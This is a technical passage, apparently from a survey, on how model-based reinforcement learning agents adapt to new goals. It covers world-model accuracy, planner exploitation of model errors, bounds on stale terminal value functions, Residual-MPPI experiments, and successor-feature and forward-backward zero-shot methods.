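In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested MuZero on new goals in Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks and, without further training, 26.5% of attempts at unseen ones. After training on 45 tasks, the figures were 77.2% and 17.7%. A similar agent without a model succeeded in 6.8% and 10.8% of attempts at the unseen tasks, respectively, so the model and the planning helped.

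MuZero kept its learned reward predictor instead of using a formula for the new task's reward, so its low scores may reflect poor reward predictions as much as a poor model. Anand and colleagues suggest both explanations. They note that the data came mostly from behaviour suited to the training tasks, and that the model may have over-represented the features those tasks needed. Also training the model to reconstruct the camera image made little difference, with success rates of 25.0% and 18.5% on the unseen tasks.

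### Good scores from inaccurate models

Many later agents also train the model to predict its own next latent state, which should make it less specific to one reward. Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, introduced such an agent, TD-MPC, and tested how well its parts transferred from walking to running. They trained it to walk in simulated two-legged and four-legged bodies, then continued training with a reward for running. When every part of the agent could change, it learned to run with considerably less training than an agent starting from scratch. Freezing the encoder made almost no difference, but freezing the dynamics model as well slowed learning substantially.

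The body and the ground were the same in both tasks, so a complete model of the physics would have needed no retraining. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the dynamics model tends to encode behaviour specific to the task. The walking reward may have shaped the model, or the model may have lacked data on fast movement, and their experiment can't separate these two causes. Even the slowest version could relearn its reward predictor, value function and policy, whereas a planner given only a new cost function has to use the model it already has.

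Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, measured the accuracy of such models directly. Their measure, *latent rollout consistency* (LRC), starts a model from one observation and gives it a recorded sequence of *H* actions. It compares the latent state that the model predicts, $\hat z_H$, with the one that the encoder computes from what really happened, $z_H$:

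$$\mathrm{LRC}(H)=R^2(z_H,\hat z_H).$$

The statistic R² is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

They applied this to a 317-million-parameter version of TD-MPC2, the successor to TD-MPC, trained on 30 simulated control tasks. At 30 steps, the rank correlation between reward and LRC across the tasks was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero. On several tasks, including most of those with a walking body, the agent earned nearly the maximum reward with an LRC close to zero. LRC counts errors in every part of the latent state, including parts that no cost would use, so it could be too strict a measure. But in tests on three simpler tasks, the researchers also translated the predictions into physical quantities such as angles and speeds, and the accuracy of these translated predictions mostly agreed with LRC on which models were better.

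TD-MPC2 can do well with a poor model because it plans only three steps ahead and relies on a learned value function for the rest. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested the dynamics model on its own by removing the learned reward, value and policy networks from agents trained on the three simpler tasks. They trained a small network to estimate physical quantities from the latent state, wrote a cost function by hand and planned with the frozen dynamics. They kept the original goal, but someone giving the agent a new goal would follow the same procedure.

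On the two tasks that involved swinging a hanging pole upright, the outcome depended on whether the model was trained on physical measurements or images. Models trained on physical measurements scored about 900 out of 1,000 on both tasks, matching the complete agent, once the planner looked at least 20 to 50 steps ahead. Models trained on images levelled off at about 550 on one and 400 on the other. On the third task, reaching a target with an arm, both kinds of model succeeded when planning just one step ahead.

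Part of the gap arises because a single image doesn't show velocity. When the researchers gave the true velocities to an image-based TD-MPC2 agent balancing a pole on a cart, its LRC at ten steps rose from 30% to 81%. But accuracy over ten steps is not enough for a longer task. The researchers also tested LeWM, a model trained without any reward, on the cart and pole. The image-based version had an LRC of 97% at ten steps, but planning with it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 for a version trained on physical measurements. Leaving the reward out of training removes the bias towards an old goal, but the model can still be too inaccurate to plan with.

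A high score on the old task is therefore weak evidence that an agent's model can work for a new one. A more useful test would measure how well the model predicts the quantities in the new cost function, over the full length of a plan and in the states that the new plan would visit.

### How planning magnifies model errors

A planner chooses the plan with the best predicted score. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, so the planner tends to favour plans whose scores are too high. This is called *model exploitation*. Suppose 4,500 plans are equally good and the model's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The chosen plan's predicted score will then be about 3.6σ better than its true score, on average. Real candidate plans share many of their errors, which weakens the effect. But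 CEM narrows its search around the best-scoring plans, so it can converge on plans that score well because of an error.

Changing the goal makes a planner more likely to exploit errors in its model if the agent learned by acting. During training, a plan that exploited an error in favour of the old reward led the agent to where the model was wrong, and the resulting data corrected the model. Errors that favour the new cost have not been corrected this way. For example, if a robot has always earned its reward by keeping to the middle of a corridor, its model may never have learned that walls are solid. If the new cost is the distance to a desk in the next room, the planner may choose a route through the wall.

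He and colleagues observed part of this mechanism in Cart Pole. When they removed the policy prior, the search moved towards actions that the agent rarely took, and the trajectories it simulated had larger prediction errors. They didn't test whether those errors mostly made the trajectories look better than they were.

### Broader data, penalties and learning during use

The most direct way to prepare a model for a change of goal is to vary its training data, which can make it accurate in places the old goal did not require visiting. The wandering recordings that Sobal and colleagues used had this variety, and PLDM did far worse once they removed the passages through the door. Variety can matter more than quantity. In one block-pushing experiment, training on 16,000 recordings spread over four block shapes led to 51.9% success on unseen shapes, compared with 45.8% when all 16,000 came from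 a single shape.

That comparison comes from Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, whose main subject is updating a model during use.

Where the data has gaps, the planner can try to stay out of them. A common method is to train several models on the same data from different starting weights and add their disagreement to the cost:

$$\ell'(x,u)=\ell(x,u)+\beta\,D(x,u),$$

where *D* measures how far apart their predictions are and β sets the size of the penalty. Models tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree where they have little. MuZero's policy prior also keeps the search where the model is more accurate, but it does so by favouring the old policy, whereas disagreement can be computed for any goal. The drawback is that a large β may rule out the unfamiliar states that the new goal requires. Nor does the penalty help with something that every model ignores.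 Models trained only on the cost of pressing the switch could all agree that the lamp never changes.

Updating the model during use mainly addresses changes in the dynamics or environment. AdaJEPA carries out the first part of a plan and compares the latent state it predicted with the state that actually followed. It then adjusts a few layers of its networks to reduce the error and plans again. One small adjustment, based on the five most recent observations, adds 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning and needs no rewards or demonstrations.

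Wang and colleagues found that this raised the success rate in mazes with unfamiliar layouts from 53% to 66%, and to 79% when they adjusted a different layer of the predictor. It nearly doubled the success rate on unseen block shapes. The gains were much smaller when they changed the physics of a familiar maze. With a lighter agent, success rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the search method. With stronger damping, it rose by 0 to 3 points, which is within the variation between repeated tests. The frozen model already performed well under both changes, perhaps because it receives three recent frames and can detect the altered motion from them.

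The same updates can help with a new goal that leads the agent into states the model predicts badly. But the agent has to act on a wrong prediction before it can correct it, which is too late if the error sends it over a cliff. The updates also work by comparing latent states, so they cannot correct for anything the encoder leaves out. If the encoder ignores the lamp, switching the lamp on or off causes no prediction error, and the agent will need a differently trained encoder before it can pursue a goal that involves the lamp.

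## What happens when the value function was learned for the old goal?

A planner with an accurate model and a correctly written new reward can still pursue the old goal if it uses a terminal value function $\bar V$ learned under the old reward. This *stale value function* scores everything beyond the planning horizon, and the harm it does depends heavily on the horizon's length.

### A bound on the loss

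Let $V^*$ be the optimal value function for the new reward, and suppose $\bar V$ differs from it by at most *e* in any state. Suppose also that the model is exact and the search always finds the best plan, so the terminal value is the only source of error. The planner looks *H* steps ahead, carries out one action and replans. We can bound its loss in three steps.

1. The optimal form of the Bellman operator, $\mathcal T v(s)=\max_a\mathbb E[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')]$, gives the best score from one step of lookahead. It leaves $V^*$ unchanged. If two functions differ by at most *e*, applying $\mathcal T$ to both shrinks the difference to at most γ*e*, because the reward is the same and the next value is discounted once. After *H*−1 applications, $\mathcal T^{H-1}\bar V$ is within $\gamma^{H-1}e$ of $V^*$.
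2. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a planner that searches *H* steps and carries out only the first action makes the same choice as one that looks a single step ahead with $\mathcal T^{H-1}\bar V$ as its values.
3. A one-step planner whose values are wrong by at most ε can overrate the next state it picks by ε and underrate the best alternative by ε. This costs at most 2γε per decision, or 2γε/(1−γ) over all future decisions.

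Substituting $\varepsilon=\gamma^{H-1}e$ gives

$$V^*(s)-V^{\text{planner}}(s)\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma^H e}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Reinforcement Learning for POMDP* (Bhattacharya, Badyal et al., 2020) gives a more general version for planners that also simulate a fixed policy before applying the terminal value.

The size of *e* depends on how much the reward changed. Suppose the old value function was exact and the new reward differs from the old one by at most *d* at each step. The return of any policy then changes by at most *d* + γ*d* + γ²*d* + …, which is *d*/(1−γ). The best achievable return also changes by at most this amount, so *e* is at most *d*/(1−γ).

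With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, if the reward changes by up to 0.1 per step, *e* can be as large as 10. The bounds are then as follows.

| Horizon *H* | γ^H | Largest loss, replanning every step | Largest loss, finishing each plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.970 | 1,941 | 653 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 1,210 | 31 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 13 | 0.13 |

No policy can lose more than 100 here, so the bound for replanning every step is uninformative until the horizon reaches about 300 steps. That is about 100 times TD-MPC2's planning horizon.

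The last column uses a smaller bound, $2\gamma^H e/(1-\gamma^H)$, from *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (Lowrey et al., 2018). The paper describes a planner that replans after every action, but its proof assumes the planner carries out all *H* planned actions before replanning. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) derives a bound with the same denominator and states this assumption explicitly. Under this assumption, the bound is smaller because the stale value affects a choice once every *H* steps instead of at every step. Applying the bound to ordinary MPC would make short horizons look much safer than they are.

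Both bounds describe the worst case. If $\bar V$ were 10 too high in every state, *e* would be 10, but the planner would still rank all its plans correctly in a task that never ends. A stale value does harm when it makes the wrong final state look better than the right one.

### A corridor with the goal moved to the other end

An agent starts in cell 5 of a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 10. It moves one cell left or right per step, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. The old reward was 1 for reaching cell 0, the new reward is 1 for reaching cell 10, and γ is 0.9. The old value of a cell *s* between the ends is $0.9^{\,s-1}$, so cell 1 is worth 1 and cell 8 is worth 0.478. Both end cells have a value of 0 because the episode ends there.

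The planner scores plans with the new reward and the old values. From cell 5, the best plans in each direction score as follows.

| Horizon | Best plan to the left | Best plan to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ends in cell 2: 0.9³ × 0.9 = 0.656 | Ends in cell 8: 0.9³ × 0.478 = 0.349 |
| 5 | Ends in cell 2: 0.9⁵ × 0.9 = 0.531 | Reaches cell 10: 0.9⁴ = 0.656 |

With a horizon of 3, the new goal is out of range and the agent walks left. It never enters cell 0, because doing so now earns nothing and ends the episode. But the cells beside cell 0 keep their old values, so the agent moves back and forth between cells 1 and 4 forever. With a horizon of 5, the planner finds a plan that reaches cell 10, and the agent walks straight there. If it had started in cell 4, a horizon of 5 would have been too short.

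In this corridor, the old values are worse than no terminal value. Without a terminal value, all three-step plans from cell 5 would tie, and the planner could choose among them at random. About 71% of the time, it would reach cell 7 before cell 0, and from cell 7 it would find the goal.

The example also shows how loose the bound is. The old and new values differ by at most 0.57, and the most the agent can lose from cell 5 is 0.656. The bound does not fall below 0.656 until the horizon reaches 28 steps, although a horizon of 5 is enough.

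### Old values on simulated robots

In *Residual-MPPI*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared planners with and without an old value function. They trained policies to move four simulated robots forward and then added a second reward. HalfCheetah lost points for bending a hind leg and Swimmer for bending its first joint. Hopper earned points for height and Ant for moving sideways. The planners looked only 2 to 8 steps ahead and had to do well on the sum of the old and new rewards.

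Their own method, Residual-MPPI, needs the old policy but not the old reward or value function. It runs MPPI on thousands of noisy variants of the old policy's actions. The score of a plan is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(r_{\text{new}}(x_t,u_t)+\omega'\log\pi(u_t|x_t)\big),$$

where $r_{\text{new}}$ is the added reward and $\pi(u|x)$ is the probability with which the old policy would take action *u* in state *x*. The weight ω′ sets how much the old task counts.

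The table gives average total reward over 500 episodes. SAC, or soft actor-critic, is the reinforcement learning method that trained the original policies.

| Method | How it works | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Hopper | Ant | Ant's sideways speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | No adaptation | 1,001 | −245 | 7,253 | 6,334 | 0.16 |
| Full-MPPI | Both rewards, no help from the old policy | −3,595 | −1,687 | 21 | −2,768 | 0.00 |
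| Guided-MPPI | Both rewards, samples near the old policy | 1,850 | −149 | 6,121 | 5,161 | 0.16 |
| Valued-MPPI | Guided-MPPI plus the old value function | 1,761 | −206 | 7,244 | 6,437 | 0.21 |
| Greedy-MPPI | New reward only, samples near the old policy | 1,940 | −59 | 7,367 | 6,104 | 1.01 |
| Residual-MPPI | New reward plus the old policy's log-probability | 1,936 | −60 | 7,363 | 6,847 | 0.86 |
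| Residual-SAC, 200,000 steps | Retrains without the old reward | −265 | −209 | 3,543 | −1,176 | 0.00 |
| Residual-SAC, 4 million steps | The same, with more data | 2,185 | −11 | 7,683 | 6,963 | 1.25 |
| Fulltask-SAC | Trains a policy on both rewards | 2,150 | −4 | 7,825 | 7,409 | 4.31 |

Guided-MPPI and Valued-MPPI differ only in the terminal value, so comparing them isolates its effect. The old values raised total reward in Ant and Hopper and lowered it in HalfCheetah and Swimmer. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the original policies with imitations of them.

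The separate scores for the two rewards help explain this. The old values improved performance on the old task for all four robots. In HalfCheetah and Swimmer, the old way of moving relied on bending the joint that was now penalized, and Valued-MPPI bent it more than Guided-MPPI did. In Hopper, staying upright earns both rewards, so the old values also raised the new reward. In Ant, nearly all the gain was in forward movement. An old value function can therefore help when the new objective keeps most of the old one, but the agent may show little of the behaviour the user added.

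In Ant, Valued-MPPI closed only 10% of the gap between the old policy and the policy trained on both rewards, while Residual-MPPI closed 48%. Residual-MPPI also closed 81% of the gap in HalfCheetah, 77% in Swimmer and 19% in Hopper. Its dynamics model was trained on about 200,000 steps, judging by the paper's settings, though the text gives 2,000 in one place. Residual-SAC performed far worse than Residual-MPPI with that much data, but outperformed it on all four robots with 4 million steps.

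The researchers also tried Prompt-DT, a policy that adapts to an example trajectory given as a prompt, on another version of Ant. Its total reward fell from 686 to 678 with a prompt from the old task, and to 626 with a prompt from an expert on the combined task. Residual-MPPI raised its own policy's reward from 785 to 872.

### What the old policy's log-probability contains

Wang and colleagues argue that the log-probability informs the planner about effects beyond its horizon. It does, but what it adds is the old value function in another form. Their method assumes a *maximum-entropy* policy, one trained to earn reward while keeping its actions as random as possible. When each action has a single possible result, the optimal policy of this kind satisfies

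$$\alpha\log\pi(u|x)=r_{\text{old}}(x,u)+\gamma V_{\text{old}}(x')-V_{\text{old}}(x),$$

where *x*′ is the next state and α sets how much randomness counts. Adding this up over a plan cancels every intermediate value:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(u_t|x_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_{\text{old}}(x_t,u_t)+\gamma^H V_{\text{old}}(x_H)-V_{\text{old}}(x_0).$$

The last term is the same for every plan, so scoring plans by log-probability is equivalent to scoring them by the old reward and the old terminal value. This is useful when a user has the policy but not the reward, as often happens with a policy learned from demonstrations. The terminal value is still stale, however, so the scores leave out any new reward earned after the horizon.

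If everything were exact and the weights matched, Residual-MPPI and Valued-MPPI would rank plans the same way, so the differences in the table must come from errors in the learned networks, the discounting or the weights. The researchers set ω′, the weight on the log-probability, to 0.0000001 in HalfCheetah and 0.0000002 in Hopper. Greedy-MPPI, which omits the log-probability, matched Residual-MPPI in those two tasks and in Swimmer. Sampling near the old policy probably preserved the old behaviour in all three. The log-probability clearly helped only in Ant.

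### Keeping a champion driver on the track

The log-probability mattered more in a longer and harder task, the realistic racing game Gran Turismo Sport. GT Sophy 1.0, a trained policy that has beaten the game's best human players, often cuts across the grass, which would be dangerous with a real car. Wang and colleagues added a large penalty for leaving the course. They had GT Sophy's policy network but not its value function, so they could not test Valued-MPPI.

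| Method | Laps of training data | Lap time (seconds) | Steps off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy 1.0, unadapted | – | 117.77 | 93.13 |
| Residual-MPPI | About 2,000 | 123.34 | 9.03 |
| Residual-MPPI, model fine-tuned | About 2,100 | 122.93 | 4.43 |
| Residual-SAC | About 2,000 | No complete lap | – |
| Residual-SAC | Over 80,000 | 130.00 | 0.87 |

After fine-tuning its dynamics model on about 100 laps of its own driving, Residual-MPPI cut the time spent off course by 95% and drove 4% slower. Residual-SAC used almost 40 times as much data. It left the course even less often but drove 10% slower than GT Sophy, mostly keeping to the middle of the road. Which result is better depends on how much lap time matters compared with staying on the course. The experiment didn't include a policy retrained on both the full original reward and the penalty, so it doesn't show how close either method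 came to the best possible trade-off.

Full-MPPI, Guided-MPPI and Greedy-MPPI never completed a lap. The planner looked 15 steps ahead, or 1.5 seconds at ten decisions per second, which is too short to prepare for many corners. Greedy-MPPI also had no reason to drive fast, since it could stay on the course by not moving. The old policy's log-probability term supplied the information about racing that these planners lacked. The old policy was trained without the extra penalty for touching the grass, but that penalty changes little about how to take a corner well. If the new task had been to drive the track in the opposite direction, the same term would have penalized nearly every useful action.

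### When the proposed actions are stale too

An old policy can also limit which plans a planner evaluates. In Ant, Residual-MPPI added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to torques that range from −1 to 1. With 5,000 samples, a planned torque could hardly differ from the old policy's torque by more than 0.02. None of the planners that sampled this way exceeded a sideways speed of 1.01, while the policy trained on both rewards reached 4.31.

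Guided-MPPI had the full reward and still moved sideways at 0.16, the same speed as the old policy. Stale proposals can't be the only cause, because Greedy-MPPI reached 1.01 from the same kind of samples. The proposals limited how far the behaviour could change, but Guided-MPPI's short-sighted score must explain why it changed so little within that limit.

Dropping the old policy does not solve the problem by itself. Full-MPPI dropped it and failed on all four robots, because good plans are very rare among random ones. More noise helps on some tasks, such as Swimmer, where too little noise kept the planner from finding better actions. In Hopper, however, low noise made the robot more stable.

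Sikchi and colleagues draw some of their samples from the policy and the rest from around the previous plan. They deliberately keep the search close to the policy because the value function is learned from that policy's actions, and training can become unstable if the planner acts very differently. This is sensible while the goal stays the same, but after the goal changes, a planner needs enough samples from outside the old policy to find plans that policy would never produce.

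### Longer horizons

Extending the planning horizon reduces the influence of the terminal value, whatever is wrong with it. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) shows that, with the same imperfect value function, a longer horizon improved control of a pendulum whose motor is too weak to swing it upright in one go. Lowrey and colleagues trained a value function for a simulated humanoid getting up off the floor, then enlarged the humanoid's head so that the values no longer fitted its body. Longer horizons partly compensated for the mismatch. Neither experiment replaced the reward, so they support the general principle but don't show how long the horizon must be for a new goal.

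A longer horizon also makes the planner rely more on its model. Sikchi and colleagues' bound has a model-error term that grows with *H*, but divides it by 1−γ^H, which also grows. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible value, the two effects cancel exactly. A model that misplaces a share δ of the probability then adds $2\gamma\delta R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ to the bound at every horizon, twice the limit from the simulation lemma. The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer a short horizon in this case.

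The practical reasons against a long horizon are stronger. Wang and colleagues found in their ablations that extending the horizon too far lowered performance on some robots, which they attribute to inaccurate dynamics. A longer horizon also makes the search harder, since each extra step adds actions to choose. In Gran Turismo, the planner had a tenth of a second per decision, so a longer horizon left time for fewer samples. Sometimes no practical horizon reaches the new goal, and then the value function itself has to change.

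### A different komi in Go

In the board game Go, the effects of a stale value function can be studied separately from model error, because a program can simulate the rules perfectly. White receives extra points, called *komi*, to compensate for moving second. Changing the komi can change who wins, but not which moves are legal. If Black finishes 5 points ahead on the board, White wins by 2.5 points with a komi of 7.5, but Black wins by 1.5 with a komi of 3.5.

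Programs in the style of AlphaGo Zero typically train at a single komi. They use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations. A policy prior like MuZero's guides the search, and a value network estimates who will win from the positions where it stops. If someone lowers the komi from 7.5 to 3.5, the value network still evaluates a 5-point lead for Black as a loss. The search corrects this only where it reaches the end of the game and counts the score under the new komi, and in the opening it stops long before then. Go has no discounting, so γ^H stays at 1 and searching deeper doesn't tighten the bound unless the search reaches the end of the game.

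The policy prior can mislead the search too. Changing the komi can change which player is ahead, and a player who is behind needs to take risks that a player who is ahead should avoid. During training, KataGo, introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), adds random noise to the policy prior at the root of the search tree to help discover unexpected moves. The same noise could help a search consider other moves when the prior's suggestions suit the wrong komi.

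KataGo avoids most of the problem by taking the komi as an input to its network and playing training games at many values. One set of weights can then evaluate the same position under different komi. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes a similar program. Once a program plays well, an extreme komi makes the result of a game from the empty board almost certain, so the program learns little from it. SAI therefore draws the komi from a range that narrows as the network improves. To get close games at a wide range of komi, it also starts some games from lopsided positions and sets the komi to whatever the network estimates is fair.

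### Values that take the goal as an input

Morita, Yamamori and colleagues (2024) apply the same approach to robots in *Goal-Conditioned Terminal Value Estimation for Real-time and Multi-task Model Predictive Control*. They replace $\bar V(x)$ with $\bar V(x,g)$, where *g* describes the goal, so the terminal value changes when the user changes *g*. For each training episode, they choose a random goal, solve the planning problem for it and train the network to predict the resulting cost. In simulation, their two-legged wheeled robot followed a figure-of-eight path over sloping ground in real time while a separate planner updated the goal.

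In *TACTIC* (2026), an MPPI planner succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at a maze task with a goal-conditioned terminal value, and in 2 of 10 without one. If the terminal value had no effect, a gain at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. A value function can also take inputs other than the goal. The one in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* also takes the position of an obstacle, so it remains valid when the obstacle moves.

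Hu and Xu (2026) report larger tests in *VPFlow*. Their planner learns from recorded trajectories by treating any later state as if it had been the goal. If the agent reached that state *d* steps later and each step before it gives a reward of −1, the return is $-(1-\gamma^d)/(1-\gamma)$. The network can learn this number directly, without relying on its own earlier estimates. On 17 datasets with direct measurements of the state, VPFlow succeeded in 63.2% of attempts, against 32.9% for the best comparable model-free method. On 13 image datasets, the figures were 37.6% and 27.5%. VPFlow also outperformed PLDM and TD-MPC2.

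This success depends on the new task also being a place to reach. VPFlow's encoder and dynamics model learn only what helps to predict progress towards a goal, and they predict future latent states far less accurately than a model trained to do so. Training them to predict those states better lowered the success rate. By the logic of value equivalence, such a model may leave out information that a different kind of objective needs. Successor features cover a wider range of new rewards, namely weighted sums of a set of features, but someone has to choose those features before training.

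### Relearning the values inside the model

If the value function's existing inputs can't express the new reward, an agent can learn a new value function from simulated experience. It plans from states in its model using the new reward, then trains the value network on the resulting scores. If each round covered every state and the network fitted the scores exactly, planning *H* steps ahead would multiply the remaining error by γ^H. At γ = 0.99, ten rounds with a 50-step horizon would cut the error to 0.66% of its original size, the same reduction as a single 500-step search.

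Whether an update reduces the error in the values depends on how it is done. Efroni and colleagues study a seemingly natural variant that uses the search only to choose actions, then updates the values using a few of those actions and the old values of the states they lead to. They construct a case where this increases the error. Storing the values that the search computed avoids the problem.

Lowrey and colleagues' results give an idea of how much experience and computation it takes to learn a new value function. Their agent learned to make a simulated humanoid stand up using 96 seconds of experience and 24 hours of processor time, and to turn a cube in a robot hand with about one hour of processor time. It started without a useful value function, so adapting an existing one to a similar reward might take less. But their model was the exact simulator. If the model were learned, its errors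 would carry over into the new values, including any that make the new goal look easier to reach than it is.

This is still retraining, even if it needs little or no new data from the real world. The agent can act while it learns, but until the new values are ready, it has to plan with the old ones or with none. Some safety filters also use learned values, which have to be retrained when someone changes the limit they were trained on.

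## Can a policy accept a new reward without planning or retraining?

An agent can do most of the computation needed to adapt to a new reward before anyone has chosen that reward. In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, training produces many policies and predictions of where each one leads. When a user supplies a reward, a short calculation picks out a policy for it. Under the strict definition in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025), the agent may not fine-tune its networks, search with a model or do any other substantial computation at test time. HILP, which a planner outperformed in the chase between two dots, is a zero-shot method. The best-known methods rely on the fact that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward.

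### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for each step as a dot product, $r=\phi\cdot w$. The vector φ holds features of the step, such as the energy used and whether the robot is on the rug, and the weights *w* set how much each feature counts. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and then following policy π. Because *w* is the same at every step, it can come out of the sum:

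$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E^\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\phi_t\cdot w\Big]=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w,\qquad \psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E^\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\phi_t\Big].$$

The vector $\psi^\pi$ contains the *successor features* of the policy, the expected discounted total of each feature. An agent can learn them the way it learns a value function, with each feature in place of the reward. If *w* changes, the dot product of $\psi^\pi$ and the new *w* gives the policy's new value.

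Suppose a robot lives in three rooms in a row: left, middle and right. At each step it moves to a neighbouring room or stays, and the features record which room it ends up in. With γ = 0.9, the discount weights over all steps add up to 10. The robot has learned two policies, one that goes to the left room and stays there and one that goes to the right room and stays there. A user now sets *w* = (0.5, 1, 0), so the reward per step is 0.5 in the left room, 1 in the middle and 0 on the right. From the middle room, the successor features and new values are as follows.

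| First action | Features, then go left | New value | Features, then go right | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (10, 0, 0) | 5.0 | (1, 0.9, 8.1) | 1.4 |
| Stay | (9, 1, 0) | 5.5 | (0, 1, 9) | 1.0 |
| Right | (8.1, 0.9, 1) | 4.95 | (0, 0, 10) | 0 |

*Generalized policy improvement* (GPI) takes the action with the highest value in the whole table:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\max_i\;\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w.$$

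Here it chooses to stay, which has a predicted value of 5.5. That prediction assumes the robot will go left afterwards, but the robot repeats the calculation at the next step and stays again. It earns 10, the maximum possible, whereas the old policies would have earned 5 and 0. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact, GPI does at least as well in every state as the best old policy.

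GPI can still miss a reward that none of the old policies leads to. If the robot knew only the go-left policy and the new reward were in the right room, every action in the left room would have a value of 0. Reaching the right room takes two moves, and GPI calculates each action's value as if the robot turned back after the first.

### How much a library of old policies guarantees

Barreto and colleagues bound the loss from using GPI on a new task with weights *w*, given optimal policies for old tasks with weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$:

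$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^\pi(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\varepsilon\Big).$$

The distance $\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert$ measures how far the new task is from the most similar old one. Multiplying it by $\phi_{\max}$, the greatest length of a feature vector, converts that distance into reward per step. The second term, ε, is the largest error in the estimated values. The factor 2/(1−γ) adds up the losses over the future.

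In the three rooms, the nearest old weights are (1, 0, 0), at a distance of 1.12, so the bound on the loss is about 22, even though no policy can lose more than 10 and the true loss was zero. The bound would guarantee a loss of at most 1 only if the nearest old task were within 0.05 of the new one. If each weight can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a regular grid of tasks that dense would need about 5,800 policies for three features, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

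The bound also requires the features to express the new reward exactly. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) extends the guarantee to rewards they can only approximate. In Di Ventura and colleagues' version, the extra loss is at most 2/(1−γ) times the largest gap between the true reward and its approximation. At γ = 0.9, a largest gap of 0.1 per step adds at most 2 to the loss.

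In the original experiments, the features suited the new tasks well. One agent controlled a simulated two-jointed arm and trained on 4 of 12 target positions. Its performance on the other 8 improved during training, although it never practised them. But the designers had used the distances to all 12 targets as features, so the features already covered the test tasks.

*Universal successor features* replace the library with one network that takes *w* as input and learns the successor features of the best policy for each *w*. This removes the search over old policies, but the network has to generalize to weights it never trained on. The method also still requires choosing or learning the features φ.

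### Forward-backward representations

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) predicts visits to states directly instead of choosing features. The *successor measure* $M^\pi(s,a,s',a')$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s'$ and takes action $a'$ there, after starting with action $a$ in state $s$. For any reward function, multiplying each of these counts by the reward for that state and action and adding up the results gives the policy's value.

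A table of visits between all pairs of states would be enormous, and each policy would need its own. A *forward-backward* (FB) representation compresses these tables into two networks, *F* and *B*, that output vectors of *d* numbers:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a')\approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s',a')\,\rho(s',a'),\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)\cdot z.$$

Here ρ is the distribution of states and actions in the training data. Roughly, *F* describes where a policy will go from here and *B* describes how a place is reached. The *task vector* *z* selects a policy. Once a user supplies a reward, the agent computes

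$$z_r=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\big[r(s,a)\,B(s,a)\big],$$

the average of reward times *B* over the data, and then acts with $\pi_{z_r}$.

Multiplying the factorized visits by the reward and summing shows why this works. The value of $\pi_{z_r}$ is $F(s,a,z_r)\cdot z_r$, which is exactly what $\pi_{z_r}$ maximizes when it chooses an action. The policy therefore takes the best action according to its own true values, which makes it optimal. The proof holds for any bounded reward if the factorization is exact for every *z* and the agent averages over the same distribution ρ it used in training.

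Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact factorization needs *d* to be at least the number of state-action pairs. That is 400 in a world with 100 states and 4 actions, and infinite when states are continuous. If *d* is only 100 in the 400-pair world, at least 300 independent directions in the space of rewards give *z* = 0, and the agent cannot distinguish those rewards from no reward. Zheng et al. also prove that the value errors for some rewards can be arbitrarily large.

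Useful rewards may be much easier to represent than the worst case. Touati and Ollivier found that about 100 dimensions were enough for an agent working from pixels to reach places on the screen in the video game Ms. Pacman. They expect a small *d* to preserve long-range structure and blur local detail. This fits a maze experiment in which an agent with 25 dimensions often stopped right next to its goal. They also show that if *F*·*B* is wrong by at most ε on average over the data, the loss is at most 3ε/(1−γ) for rewards no larger than 1. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss below 1 point out of 100 with this bound requires an average error of about 0.003 or less.

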